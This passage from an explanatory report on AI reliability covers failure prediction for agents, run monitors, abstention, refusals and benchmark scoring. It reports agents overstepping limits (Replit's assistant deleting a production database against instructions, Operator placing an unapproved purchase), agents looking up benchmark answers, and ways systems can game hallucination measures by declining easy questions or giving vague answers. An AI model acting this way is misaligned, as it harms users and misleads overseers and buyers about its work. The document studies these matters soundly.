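The two predictors have similar Brier scores, but Birch's removes twice as large a share of the loss. Two thirds of the loss that remains for Birch Large is random, so a better anticipative predictor could lower its score only from 0.045 to 0.030. If the office can afford the extra runs, it might do better to run Birch Large several times on each letter and accept only the letters whose answers agree. Birch can already handle about 80% of the letters within the 2% tolerance, so Birch Large would have to handle more than that.

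## Predicting the failures of AI agents on long tasks

The systems considered so far give one answer to each input. An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a change to a database, and uses the result to choose the next one. Suppose the complaints office wants an agent that settles refund claims instead of just routing them. For each letter, the agent has to find the order, check it against the refund policy, work out the amount and pay the customer.

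Long tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes only about 61% of 50-step tasks. Small differences early in a run can also lead to different actions later, so an agent may settle the same claim correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

The office can try to predict a failure from the letter before the agent starts, from the agent's actions part-way through, or from the full record once it has finished. Later predictions draw on more evidence, but they may come too late. If the agent pays the customer at step 6 of 12, a warning at step 10 doesn't stop the payment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that acted before anyone could object. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite explicit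 instructions not to make such changes. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on an order he hadn't approved.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors and other dangerous systems. They found four recurring concerns besides average performance and turned them into twelve metrics for agents.

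| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task go the same way? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope with changed conditions? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
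| Safety | How much harm do failures do? | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models in their February 2026 preprint and 15 in the final version, for the machine-learning conference ICML. Those 15 models are from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used 165 of them. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds for simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest.

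Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed, but outcomes still varied between runs. To measure this, they use

$$\text{Outcome consistency}=(2\hat p-1)^2$$

for each task, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. (A mistake in the preprint's formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0.) Outcome consistency was modest for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so.

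Most models coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. That matters to an office that pays refunds, because its customers word their letters in many ways. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, though the newest models broke the rules much less often.

#### Measuring an agent's confidence

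After each run, the researchers gave the agent the full record of what it had done and asked how confident it was in its result, from 0 to 100. They chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can't see the models' internal numbers. They call it the only method available to such users, but those users could also use predictors trained on the text of past tasks. The agent also gives its confidence only after the run, so on τ-bench it has already issued any refund by then.

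Rabanser and colleagues measure discrimination by AUROC. For calibration, they sort the runs into bins by stated confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin, $\bar c_b$, with the share of runs that succeeded, $\bar y_b$:

$$\text{Calibration score}=1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert\bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of runs in bin *b* and *N* is the total. The Brier score is also subtracted from 1, so that higher is better on all three measures.

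They describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the calibration and Brier-based scores depend on it. If an agent always states 100% confidence, both scores equal its accuracy. When its accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, both rise from 0.5 to 0.8, while its AUROC stays at 0.5. Some of the improvement in calibration over time could therefore come from overconfident agents succeeding more often.

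Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily and calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Those models' confidence scores reflected how often they succeeded overall, but were no better at distinguishing the tasks they failed from the ones they completed.

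The improvement on τ-bench also started from a low level. For most models, keeping only the runs with the highest confidence gave about the same accuracy as keeping runs at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks make success easier to predict, but in their own curves, confidence was more useful on GAIA than on τ-bench. With only 26 tasks, a few unusual ones could account for much of the τ-bench result.

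#### Agents with similar accuracy

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores for all 15 agents, apparently averaged over the two benchmarks. It ranks them by the mean of their consistency, predictability and robustness scores. The table shows the top four. Its final column gives the Brier-based score of a constant guess equal to the agent's success rate.

| Rank | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC | Brier-based score | Constant guess |
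|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The agents ranked second, third and fourth have nearly the same accuracy, but the third's confidence is much less informative. That agent's scores are almost what it would get by always stating 100% confidence (0.80, 0.50 and 0.80). At least 12 of the 15 agents did worse than the constant guess. Recalibration could fix part of this, but it wouldn't improve the AUROC.

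The top-ranked agent is 5.4 percentage points less accurate than the third, but it is much better at recognising its own failures. By the AUGRC formula given earlier, in which lower is better, it scores about 0.080 and the third agent 0.094. It does better on this measure even though the accuracy gap is larger than the one between Llama 3.1 and a distilled model. But the second agent scores 0.078, so a buyer who could choose any of the three wouldn't need to give up the accuracy. These scores are rough because they are calculated from averages over two benchmarks.

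These results depend on the software that gives each model its tools, and the researchers tested only one such program per benchmark. While preparing the final version, they found that agents on GAIA could sometimes look up the answers, for example on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and they blocked the routes they found. The newest models in the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so the tracker doesn't show whether later models recognise their failures better.

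Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that capable agents will become reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly predictable, but current agents are far from that point.

### Hard tasks, weak models and bad runs

An agent can fail because the task is hard or because something went wrong on that particular run. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) that the usual way of scoring failure predictors mixes up these two causes. In their example, an agent tried ten times to fix each of two bugs in Django, a program for building websites. It fixed the easy bug nine times and the hard one once.

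Suppose a predictor gives every run on the easy bug a 90% chance of success and every run on the hard bug 10%. It uses no information about the run itself. The 10 successes and 10 failures make 100 success-failure pairs for calculating AUROC.

| Success on | Failure on | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug | Hard bug | 81 | Correct |
| Easy bug | Easy bug | 9 | Tied |
| Hard bug | Hard bug | 9 | Tied |
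| Hard bug | Easy bug | 1 | Wrong |

Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.90. But the predictor can't tell a good run from a bad run on the same bug, and its AUROC on those 18 pairs is 0.5. In general,

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where *w* is the share of pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task, $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC on those pairs, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC on the others. In the example, *w* is 18%. In the large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, it was below 0.07%. A published AUROC for such a collection therefore measures almost entirely whether the predictor can separate different tasks or different models.

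A high pooled score can still be useful. The office could use this predictor to decide which claims to give the agent, as it does with Birch's letters, but it should not use it to decide whether to stop a run.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, add the model's ability as a third cause of failure. They took 3,492 runs in which seven recent models tried once to fix each of 500 reported software problems. Then they trained predictors on the text of each run's early steps, hiding the model's name and the problem description.

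On runs that had lasted 20 steps, these predictors had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. A score based only on how many of 16 other models failed on the same problem reached 0.92. When Shi and Assunção compared runs by different models on the same problem, the predictors scored 0.60 to 0.61, while each model's overall success rate alone scored 0.72.

They then checked whether the predictors were detecting bad runs or only recognising weak models. A predictor that detects bad runs should also work when a strong model fails on a problem that a weaker one solves. In those cases, the predictors' AUROC was about 0.42, worse than chance. Adding the predictors' output to the scores for difficulty and ability barely changed the pooled AUROC.

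Shi and Assunção call their findings preliminary. Both studies come from North Carolina State University, share an author, and rely mainly on coding tasks, so independent tests on other kinds of work would be useful.

### Warnings during a run

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for signs of a bad run by comparing successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Their predictors used features such as message length, the number of errors and the tools the agent had used. The results cover about 80,000 coding runs by three older Llama models.

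| Evidence available | AUROC, all runs | AUROC, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The signs of a bad run were weak at first and became clearer later. The same trend appeared among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so the loss of short runs doesn't fully explain it. But on 67,000 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC for predicting failure stayed at about 0.50, which is chance level, even after 20 turns.

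In a separate collection covering 17 models and ten kinds of work, the more capable a model was, the harder its bad runs were to recognise. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't establish that capability is the cause. Still, a monitor that worked on a buyer's old agent may not work on a better one.

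More elaborate predictors did little better. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure early, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted. After one step, its AUROC was only 0.49 to 0.52 when comparing runs on the same task. Probes on the activations of two other models averaged about 0.51 early in the run.

Some published results also look better because of when researchers make the prediction. Testing a predictor a quarter of the way through each run requires the run's final length, which nobody knows while it is still going. One predictor had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested this way and 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns. Predicting failure from the final length alone gave 0.61.

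#### Whether stopping a run pays

Stopping an agent's run early saves money if the run was going to fail, but wastes the money already spent if it was going to succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that vendors charge for. With 2 million tokens, one agent solved 53 of 500 coding tasks when it took them in turn, and 162 when it favoured cheap tasks that it was likely to solve, judging from another model's results and its own successes so far. The higher figure overstates what a new user could achieve, because the method also used each task's average cost from the complete records.

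For another agent, they added a monitor that could stop runs after five turns. The number of tasks solved fell by between 0.6 and 4.2 on average, a difference that could be due to chance. They estimate that the monitor would need an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 on runs of the same task for stopping runs to help, but real monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55 that early.

Those thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens. If a failed run could send a refund to the wrong person, the office might accept many false alarms to prevent it, so a weaker monitor could be worth having. But even for a cautious office, a monitor that scores near 0.50 is no better than stopping runs at random.

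Some evidence favours monitors. A method called FailFast–RestartSmart restarts unpromising coding runs, and its developers report token savings of 14.6% to 20.4%. It gives no alarms during the first 20 steps and learns from whether the agent's code is passing more tests, which may explain why it does better than the early monitors. But Shi and Assunção note that restarting from scratch on its alarms raised the share of problems solved by only 0.2 percentage points.

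### Choosing between agents

As with single answers, a second attempt helps with random failures but not with systematic ones. Suppose the office tests two agents, Cedar and Dogwood, on 200 claims, and each settles 80% correctly. Cedar has a 97.5% chance of success on each of the 160 simple claims and a 10% chance on each of the 40 complicated ones. Dogwood has an 80% chance on every claim.

| | Cedar | Dogwood |
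|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in 200 runs | 40 | 40 |
| Brier score of a constant guess | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Best possible Brier score before the start | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Failures that one retry would fix | 7.5 | 32 |

If nobody can check a payment before it goes out, Cedar is the better choice. The office gives it the 160 simple claims and expects 4 errors, while Dogwood gets a fifth of any batch wrong. But if a clerk reviews every proposed payment, spots every error and makes the agent try again, Dogwood leaves only 8 claims unsettled, compared with about 32 for Cedar. Predicting failures in advance is therefore most useful when the agent's actions take effect without a check.

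Retrying is safe only if the failed run changed nothing. If the agent has already sent a wrong refund, a retry may send a second one. The office could have the agent prepare each payment without sending it, and release the money only after the check. The agent's own confidence probably isn't good enough for this check, since the highest AUROC in Princeton's tracker is 0.75 and many agents are near 0.6.

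Switching to a different agent is less useful than it seems. The best of Shi and Assunção's seven models solved 76.8% of the problems, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. Picking the right model for each problem in hindsight would therefore add 10 points, but Shi and Assunção found that chance could explain the whole gap. Extra attempts raise the total even when no model has special strengths. For example, if one agent succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%, and their results are independent, at least one of them succeeds 88% of the time. At least one of two independent attempts by the better agent succeeds 91% of the time. A program that chose a model for each new problem gained only 0.4 points over always using the best model, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

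How well the office can foresee an agent's failures depends on how much outcomes vary between tasks. In a small set of repeated coding runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attributed 53% of the variation to the difficulty of the problem, about 5% to particular models suiting particular problems, and the remaining 42% to differences between runs. In the collection with 17 models, about 70% of the variation was between combinations of model and task. So if the office has good information about the task, it may be able to foresee more than half of the variation before the agent starts.

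A description of the task may not be enough to predict whether an agent will fail. On two collections of coding tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' predictor had a pooled AUROC of only about 0.6 when it used the text of each problem and the software project the problem came from. They cite an earlier predictor that reached 0.79 on another set using only the problem statement.

Nobody can foresee the variation between runs before the agent starts. A monitor may detect some of it later, particularly in a weaker agent. The rest may depend on an event near the end of the run or leave no sign current monitors can detect, and these studies don't show which.

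To compare agents, the office should run each one several times on the same test claims, in a copy of its systems that moves no real money. It can then estimate the random part of each agent's error with the formula given for Birch Large. It should test any monitor on good and bad runs of the same claim, using only the steps before the payment. If the AUROC is close to 0.5, the office should ignore the monitor and choose between the agents by how well it can identify their failures from the letters and by which errors a clerk can catch before payment.

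## Abstention and refusal as a cheap way to become predictable

An AI system can also have its own rejection rule and decline instances itself. If a router returns a letter with a note that the destination is unclear, the office doesn't need a success predictor to withhold that letter. But a system that declines more often also makes fewer errors, so its reliability figures can improve without any new ability.

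Suppose we give three systems the same 1,000 questions. C answers all of them, D declines 400 and E declines 900. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an error loses *p* points.

| System | Answered | Correct | Wrong | Score at *p* = 0 | Score at *p* = 1 | Score at *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 700 | 400 | −200 |
| D | 600 | 540 | 60 | 540 | 480 | 360 |
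| E | 100 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 98 | 96 |

Without a penalty, the score is the number of correct answers, and C has the highest score. C and D tie at 500 points when the penalty *p* is 2/3. D leads from there until *p* reaches about 7.5, and E leads above that.

Suppose D is the same model as C, except that it sometimes declines. Of the 400 questions D declined, C must then have answered 160 correctly and 240 wrongly. If an outside predictor flagged those 400 questions and C's answers to them were withheld, C would match D, with 540 correct answers and 60 errors. A predictor that only sorted the questions into flagged and unflagged would have an AUROC of about 0.79. The best predictors in *PredictaBoard* reached only about 0.7, but some in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* exceeded 0.79.

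Comparing D with C alone is therefore unfair to C, because only D comes with a rejection rule. With a graded predictor, C's owner could also move the cut-off whenever errors became more or less serious. D's owner can't do this, because D never shows the answers it withholds, but doesn't have to collect past results or train anything.

A system can improve its score even by declining questions at random. If C declined 90% of the questions this way, it would get about 70 right and 30 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered would still be 70%, but its score at *p* = 3 would rise from −200 to −20. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a program answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate (produce a plausible falsehood),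 but it would be useless for most work.

### Lack of knowledge and policy refusals

A system may also decline a question it could answer, because its developer doesn't want it to handle that kind of request. For example, a router might refuse to process a letter that quotes a death threat, although the letter obviously belongs in the legal department. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such refusals, which are based on policy, safety or copyright, from abstention on questions that have no definite answer.

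The office needs a fallback both when the system abstains for lack of knowledge and when it refuses on policy grounds, but it should count the two separately. Abstentions are useful if they fall mainly on letters the system would misroute. Policy refusals depend on a letter's subject or wording, so clerks may be able to foresee them, but they are not evidence that the system would have misrouted the letter. If the office counts the two together, a system with strict content rules can seem good at abstaining on letters it would misroute. More information may help with abstentions, but only a change in the rules or the letter's wording will help with refusals.

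### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. It has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it declines.

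Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, but its grading instructions could still rank such a reply below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise their models for these tests, which teaches the models to guess. Adding a few hallucination tests won't stop the guessing, because most other tests still reward it. Their argument fits the 2024 *Nature* study's finding that wrong answers replaced avoidance as developers trained models further, but it doesn't establish how much of the guessing comes from grading.

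Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, when a model learns to continue text. The model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so it needs to have seen the birthday often enough. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but that would lower its benchmark scores if some of its guesses would have been right.

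On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses 0.05, the newer model scores higher. The newer model also seems to have chosen well which questions to decline, since o4-mini would have got only about 12% right if it had declined as many at random. But more than half of each model's answers were wrong, so if an error loses a full point, both models score worse than a system that declines every question.

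#### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target *t* to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and state that an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) The result is close to Chow's rule, with the target accuracy written into the question.

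If a test doesn't state the penalty for wrong answers, no imperfect model can be expected to do best at every penalty, because a model that suits a lenient grader will guess too often for a strict one. If the test states the penalty, the same model can guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Testers can then compare its right and wrong answers at several penalties to see whether it adjusts as it should.

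*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It offers partial credit for abstaining instead of announcing a penalty for wrong answers, which creates the same incentive. An abstention credit of 75%, for example, is equivalent to a penalty of 3. The scores below are averages per question.

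| Model | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt asks for a best guess | Score at penalty 1, ordinary prompt | Score at penalty 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 and Grok 4, but scored higher than both at a penalty of 1. When the prompt stated the scoring, it scored lower than both. When the prompt asked for a best guess, most of the accuracy gap also disappeared. Claude's advantage therefore seems to have come mainly from guessing less readily by default, which a sentence in the prompt can change. The researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs, so they don't present this as a controlled comparison.

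All four models remained overconfident when the scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9. Their scores were negative, so each would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answered each question twice and declined if its answers were inconsistent. With the ordinary prompt, this lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.36 but raised its score at penalty 1 from 0.02 to 0.21. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained in score. A developer who reports only accuracy therefore has a reason to leave the check out. When the prompt stated the scoring, a version of the check helped at every penalty. At penalty zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so ordinary prompts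 are closer to everyday use.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Unlike SimpleQA questions, some real requests have no correct answer. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, a dog owner says the prescribed dose is 5 mg per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. AbstentionBench mixes answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. Some leave out necessary details, while others assume something false, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training.

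Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. They also measure precision, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate, because a model could get perfect recall by declining everything. If we treat the 300 questions C got wrong as the ones to decline, and D and E are both versions of C, then D's recall is 80% and its precision is 60%. E's recall is almost 100%, but its precision is only 33% because it also declined 601 questions that C answered correctly.

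The study tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, all since replaced by newer ones. Precision was generally high, so too much abstention wasn't the main problem. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Average recall was almost the same for Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects the training was meant to improve. The models often invented the missing information and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason more made them more accurate, but their abstention recall stayed the same or fell. Results for o1 were mixed.

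The models' written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't state this. An outside predictor with access to the reasoning or the activations might therefore catch some of these cases. But when Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstentions, precision fell, because some models had learned to produce doubts about their own reasoning constantly.

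An easier remedy was a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives with every question. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness, but a buyer can add it in minutes. The automated judge used to identify abstentions agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

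One study of abstention made some of its test questions by pairing mathematics and science problems with copies that lacked the information needed to solve them. A buyer can use the same method. For example, an office testing a letter router could delete the product names from 100 old letters, run both versions, and check whether the router declines the incomplete letters and still handles the complete ones.

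### Indexes that penalise wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark with a penalty for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields. The models can't use search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. Their score is

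$$100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

where *c* counts correct answers, *i* incorrect ones, *a* abstentions and *p* partially correct answers (not the penalty, which is fixed at 1). The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right.

In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, which puts its score at about −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a system that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

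Scores have risen since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which appeared in October 2026 with the easiest questions removed, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. On these figures, Claude Fable 5.1 would lead Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about 0.54 times the credit for a correct one. A buyer who would set the penalty at a third of the credit should prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

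The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide. In August 2026, the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small could presumably answer few of the questions correctly, so it probably achieved this rate by declining to answer nearly all of them. The current leader on this measure, Gemini 4 Argon, has a rate of 4% but isn't among the top three by score, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

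Artificial Analysis also uses the benchmark in its general ranking of models. According to Raschka, a writer on machine learning, accuracy counts for 10% of that ranking and the non-hallucination rate for 5%. If the non-hallucination rate is 100% minus the hallucination rate, D would earn 9.7 of those 15 points, C 7.0 and E 6.0. A model that declined every question would still earn 5, a third of the total.

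Results also differ by subject. Models from three companies led in the six fields of the 2025 benchmark, and Jackson and colleagues recommend choosing a model by its results in the field where it will be used.

### How vendors can game the measure

A penalty discourages bad guesses, but it doesn't ensure that a system declines the right questions. Suppose another system, F, also answers 600 questions and gets 540 right, so it scores the same as D at every penalty. But F declines all 100 questions on each of four topics, even though it would have got 280 of those 400 right. F is useless to someone who works on one of those topics, while D may still answer many of their questions. Listing coverage by topic shows this difference.

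A system can also improve its hallucination rate by refusing easy questions, though this lowers its score. If D declined another 300 questions that it would have got right, its hallucination rate would fall from 13% to 8%, but it would still make all 60 of its errors. At a penalty of 1, its score would drop from 480 to 180. To detect this, the buyer can have people mark the easy questions in advance, then count how many of those the system declines. The buyer can also rerun all the declined questions with an instruction to guess. D would get 40% of its original 400 right, well below its 90% on the questions it chose to answer. If the two figures were similar, its abstentions would be no better than random.

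Vague answers are harder to catch. AA-Omniscience includes a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, but "25" counts as partially correct and carries no penalty. If D replaced its 60 errors with answers loose enough to be partially correct, its score at a penalty of 1 would rise from 480 to 540 without any more correct answers. AbstentionBench has a similar weakness, because its definition of abstention includes replies that express caveats or answer only part of the question. A reply such as "loans or mortgages" doesn't settle where to send a letter, so a buyer can recalculate the score with partial answers counted as errors, and ask the people who will use the system whether they could act on each reply.

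A system may also decline to answer more often during a test than in daily work because the test prompt encourages it, even if no one intends to deceive. Testing every candidate with the prompt it will have in daily work avoids this problem.

### Whether abstention is a real gain

If the abstentions are selective, the gain can be real. D avoids 240 of C's errors and gives up 160 correct answers, which is worthwhile wherever the harm from an error is more than two thirds of the benefit of a correct answer. Users can also see an abstention at once, whereas Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments that people are poor at recognising a model's wrong answers. The system may also be able to use internal signals of uncertainty that are unavailable to an outside predictor.

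Good abstention may not require a large model. OpenAI points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in that language, while a model that knows a little has to judge how sure it is. OpenAI also claims that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. This would support choosing a less accurate system in some cases, but the evidence is limited. AbstentionBench found little difference in abstention between small and large models. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model such as Claude 4.5 Haiku, with 16% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26%, may suit work in which it can pass the questions it can't answer to a search tool.

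One objection is that abstention moves the work to someone else. D's vendor can advertise an error rate of 10% instead of 30%, but the customer still has to handle the 400 questions D declined to answer. Those questions are probably harder than average, since C gets only 40% of them right. Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on the effort of answering them another way or the consequences of leaving them unanswered.

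A buyer can also ask the vendor for a version that gives its best answer and its confidence even when it would normally decline. The office could then set its own confidence cut-off, and a clerk who takes over a declined letter could start from the system's suggestion.

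## Testing whether the predictions hold after deployment

A buyer tests a system and its predictor on past instances, then relies on them for future ones. The future instances may differ from the past ones, which researchers call distribution shift. The system and the people who use it may also change. Some of these changes only reduce how much work the system can take on, while others let errors through without warning.

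### What can change

In the driving example, the operator lets System B drive the 700 day trips, on which it makes 7 errors, and rejects the 300 night trips. Suppose that in winter, night trips rise from 30% to 50% of the total. B's accuracy over all trips would fall from 80% to about 67%, but the operator never uses it at night. B would drive 500 trips with 5 errors, so its error rate on accepted trips would still be 1%. The operator would have to find another way to handle the 200 additional night trips.

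Now suppose the timetable stays the same, but a fifth of the day trips are in rain. The tests included no rain, and B is right on only 60% of wet trips. It makes 56 errors on the 140 wet trips and about 6 on the 560 dry ones.

| | Trips accepted | Errors | Accepted error rate | Rate the predictor expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 700 | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| More night trips | 500 | 5 | 1% | 1% |
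| Rain on a fifth of day trips | 700 | 62 | 8.8% | 1% |

If rain doesn't affect System A, A would make 70 errors on the same 700 trips, so B has lost nearly all its advantage. B becomes worse than A once more than 23% of day trips are wet. An operator who tolerates at most 2% errors would have to stop much sooner, at about 18 wet trips in 700. But the predictor still gives every day trip a 99% chance of success, because it uses only the time of day.

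These two changes affect the predictor differently because the success rate on day trips stays the same in the first and falls in the second. A predictor remains accurate if instances with the same features still have the same chance of success, even if some kinds of instance become more or less common.

Even so, a new mix of familiar cases can push the overall error rate above the limit if some accepted cases have higher error rates than others. Suppose the complaints office used its 2% tolerance to add 11 letters about several products to Birch's 800. If the 11 became 22, the expected error rate would rise to about 2.9%. Chow's rule avoids this problem because it accepts only letters that each meet the limit, so no mixture of them can exceed it.

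An update can change where a system fails and make what users have learned about it less reliable. A buyer should treat a change of settings as an update too. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation between students' results and the probes' estimates of which problems the model would find hard fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. Human difficulty would therefore be a poorer guide to the model's failures at the higher setting. The researchers trained a separate probe for each level, so they didn't measure how much worse an old probe's predictions would be after the setting changed.

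Users adapt as well. A dispatcher who is pleased with B may start giving it difficult day routes that used to go to human drivers. Customers who write to the complaints office may notice that letters about one product get faster replies, and refer to a second product only as "the other matter". The product count would then classify these letters as safe.

Some people deliberately look for weak spots. If an agent that pays refunds makes errors on 1% of accepted claims, that rate is reliable only if nobody is choosing claims to make it fail. A fraudster who finds wording that triggers an overpayment can send 50 similar claims, and the agent may get all of them wrong.

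### How ADeLe does on new kinds of question

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* tested how well predictions hold up on increasingly unfamiliar questions. It used the method mentioned earlier, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which predicts success from ratings of what each question demands. The figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

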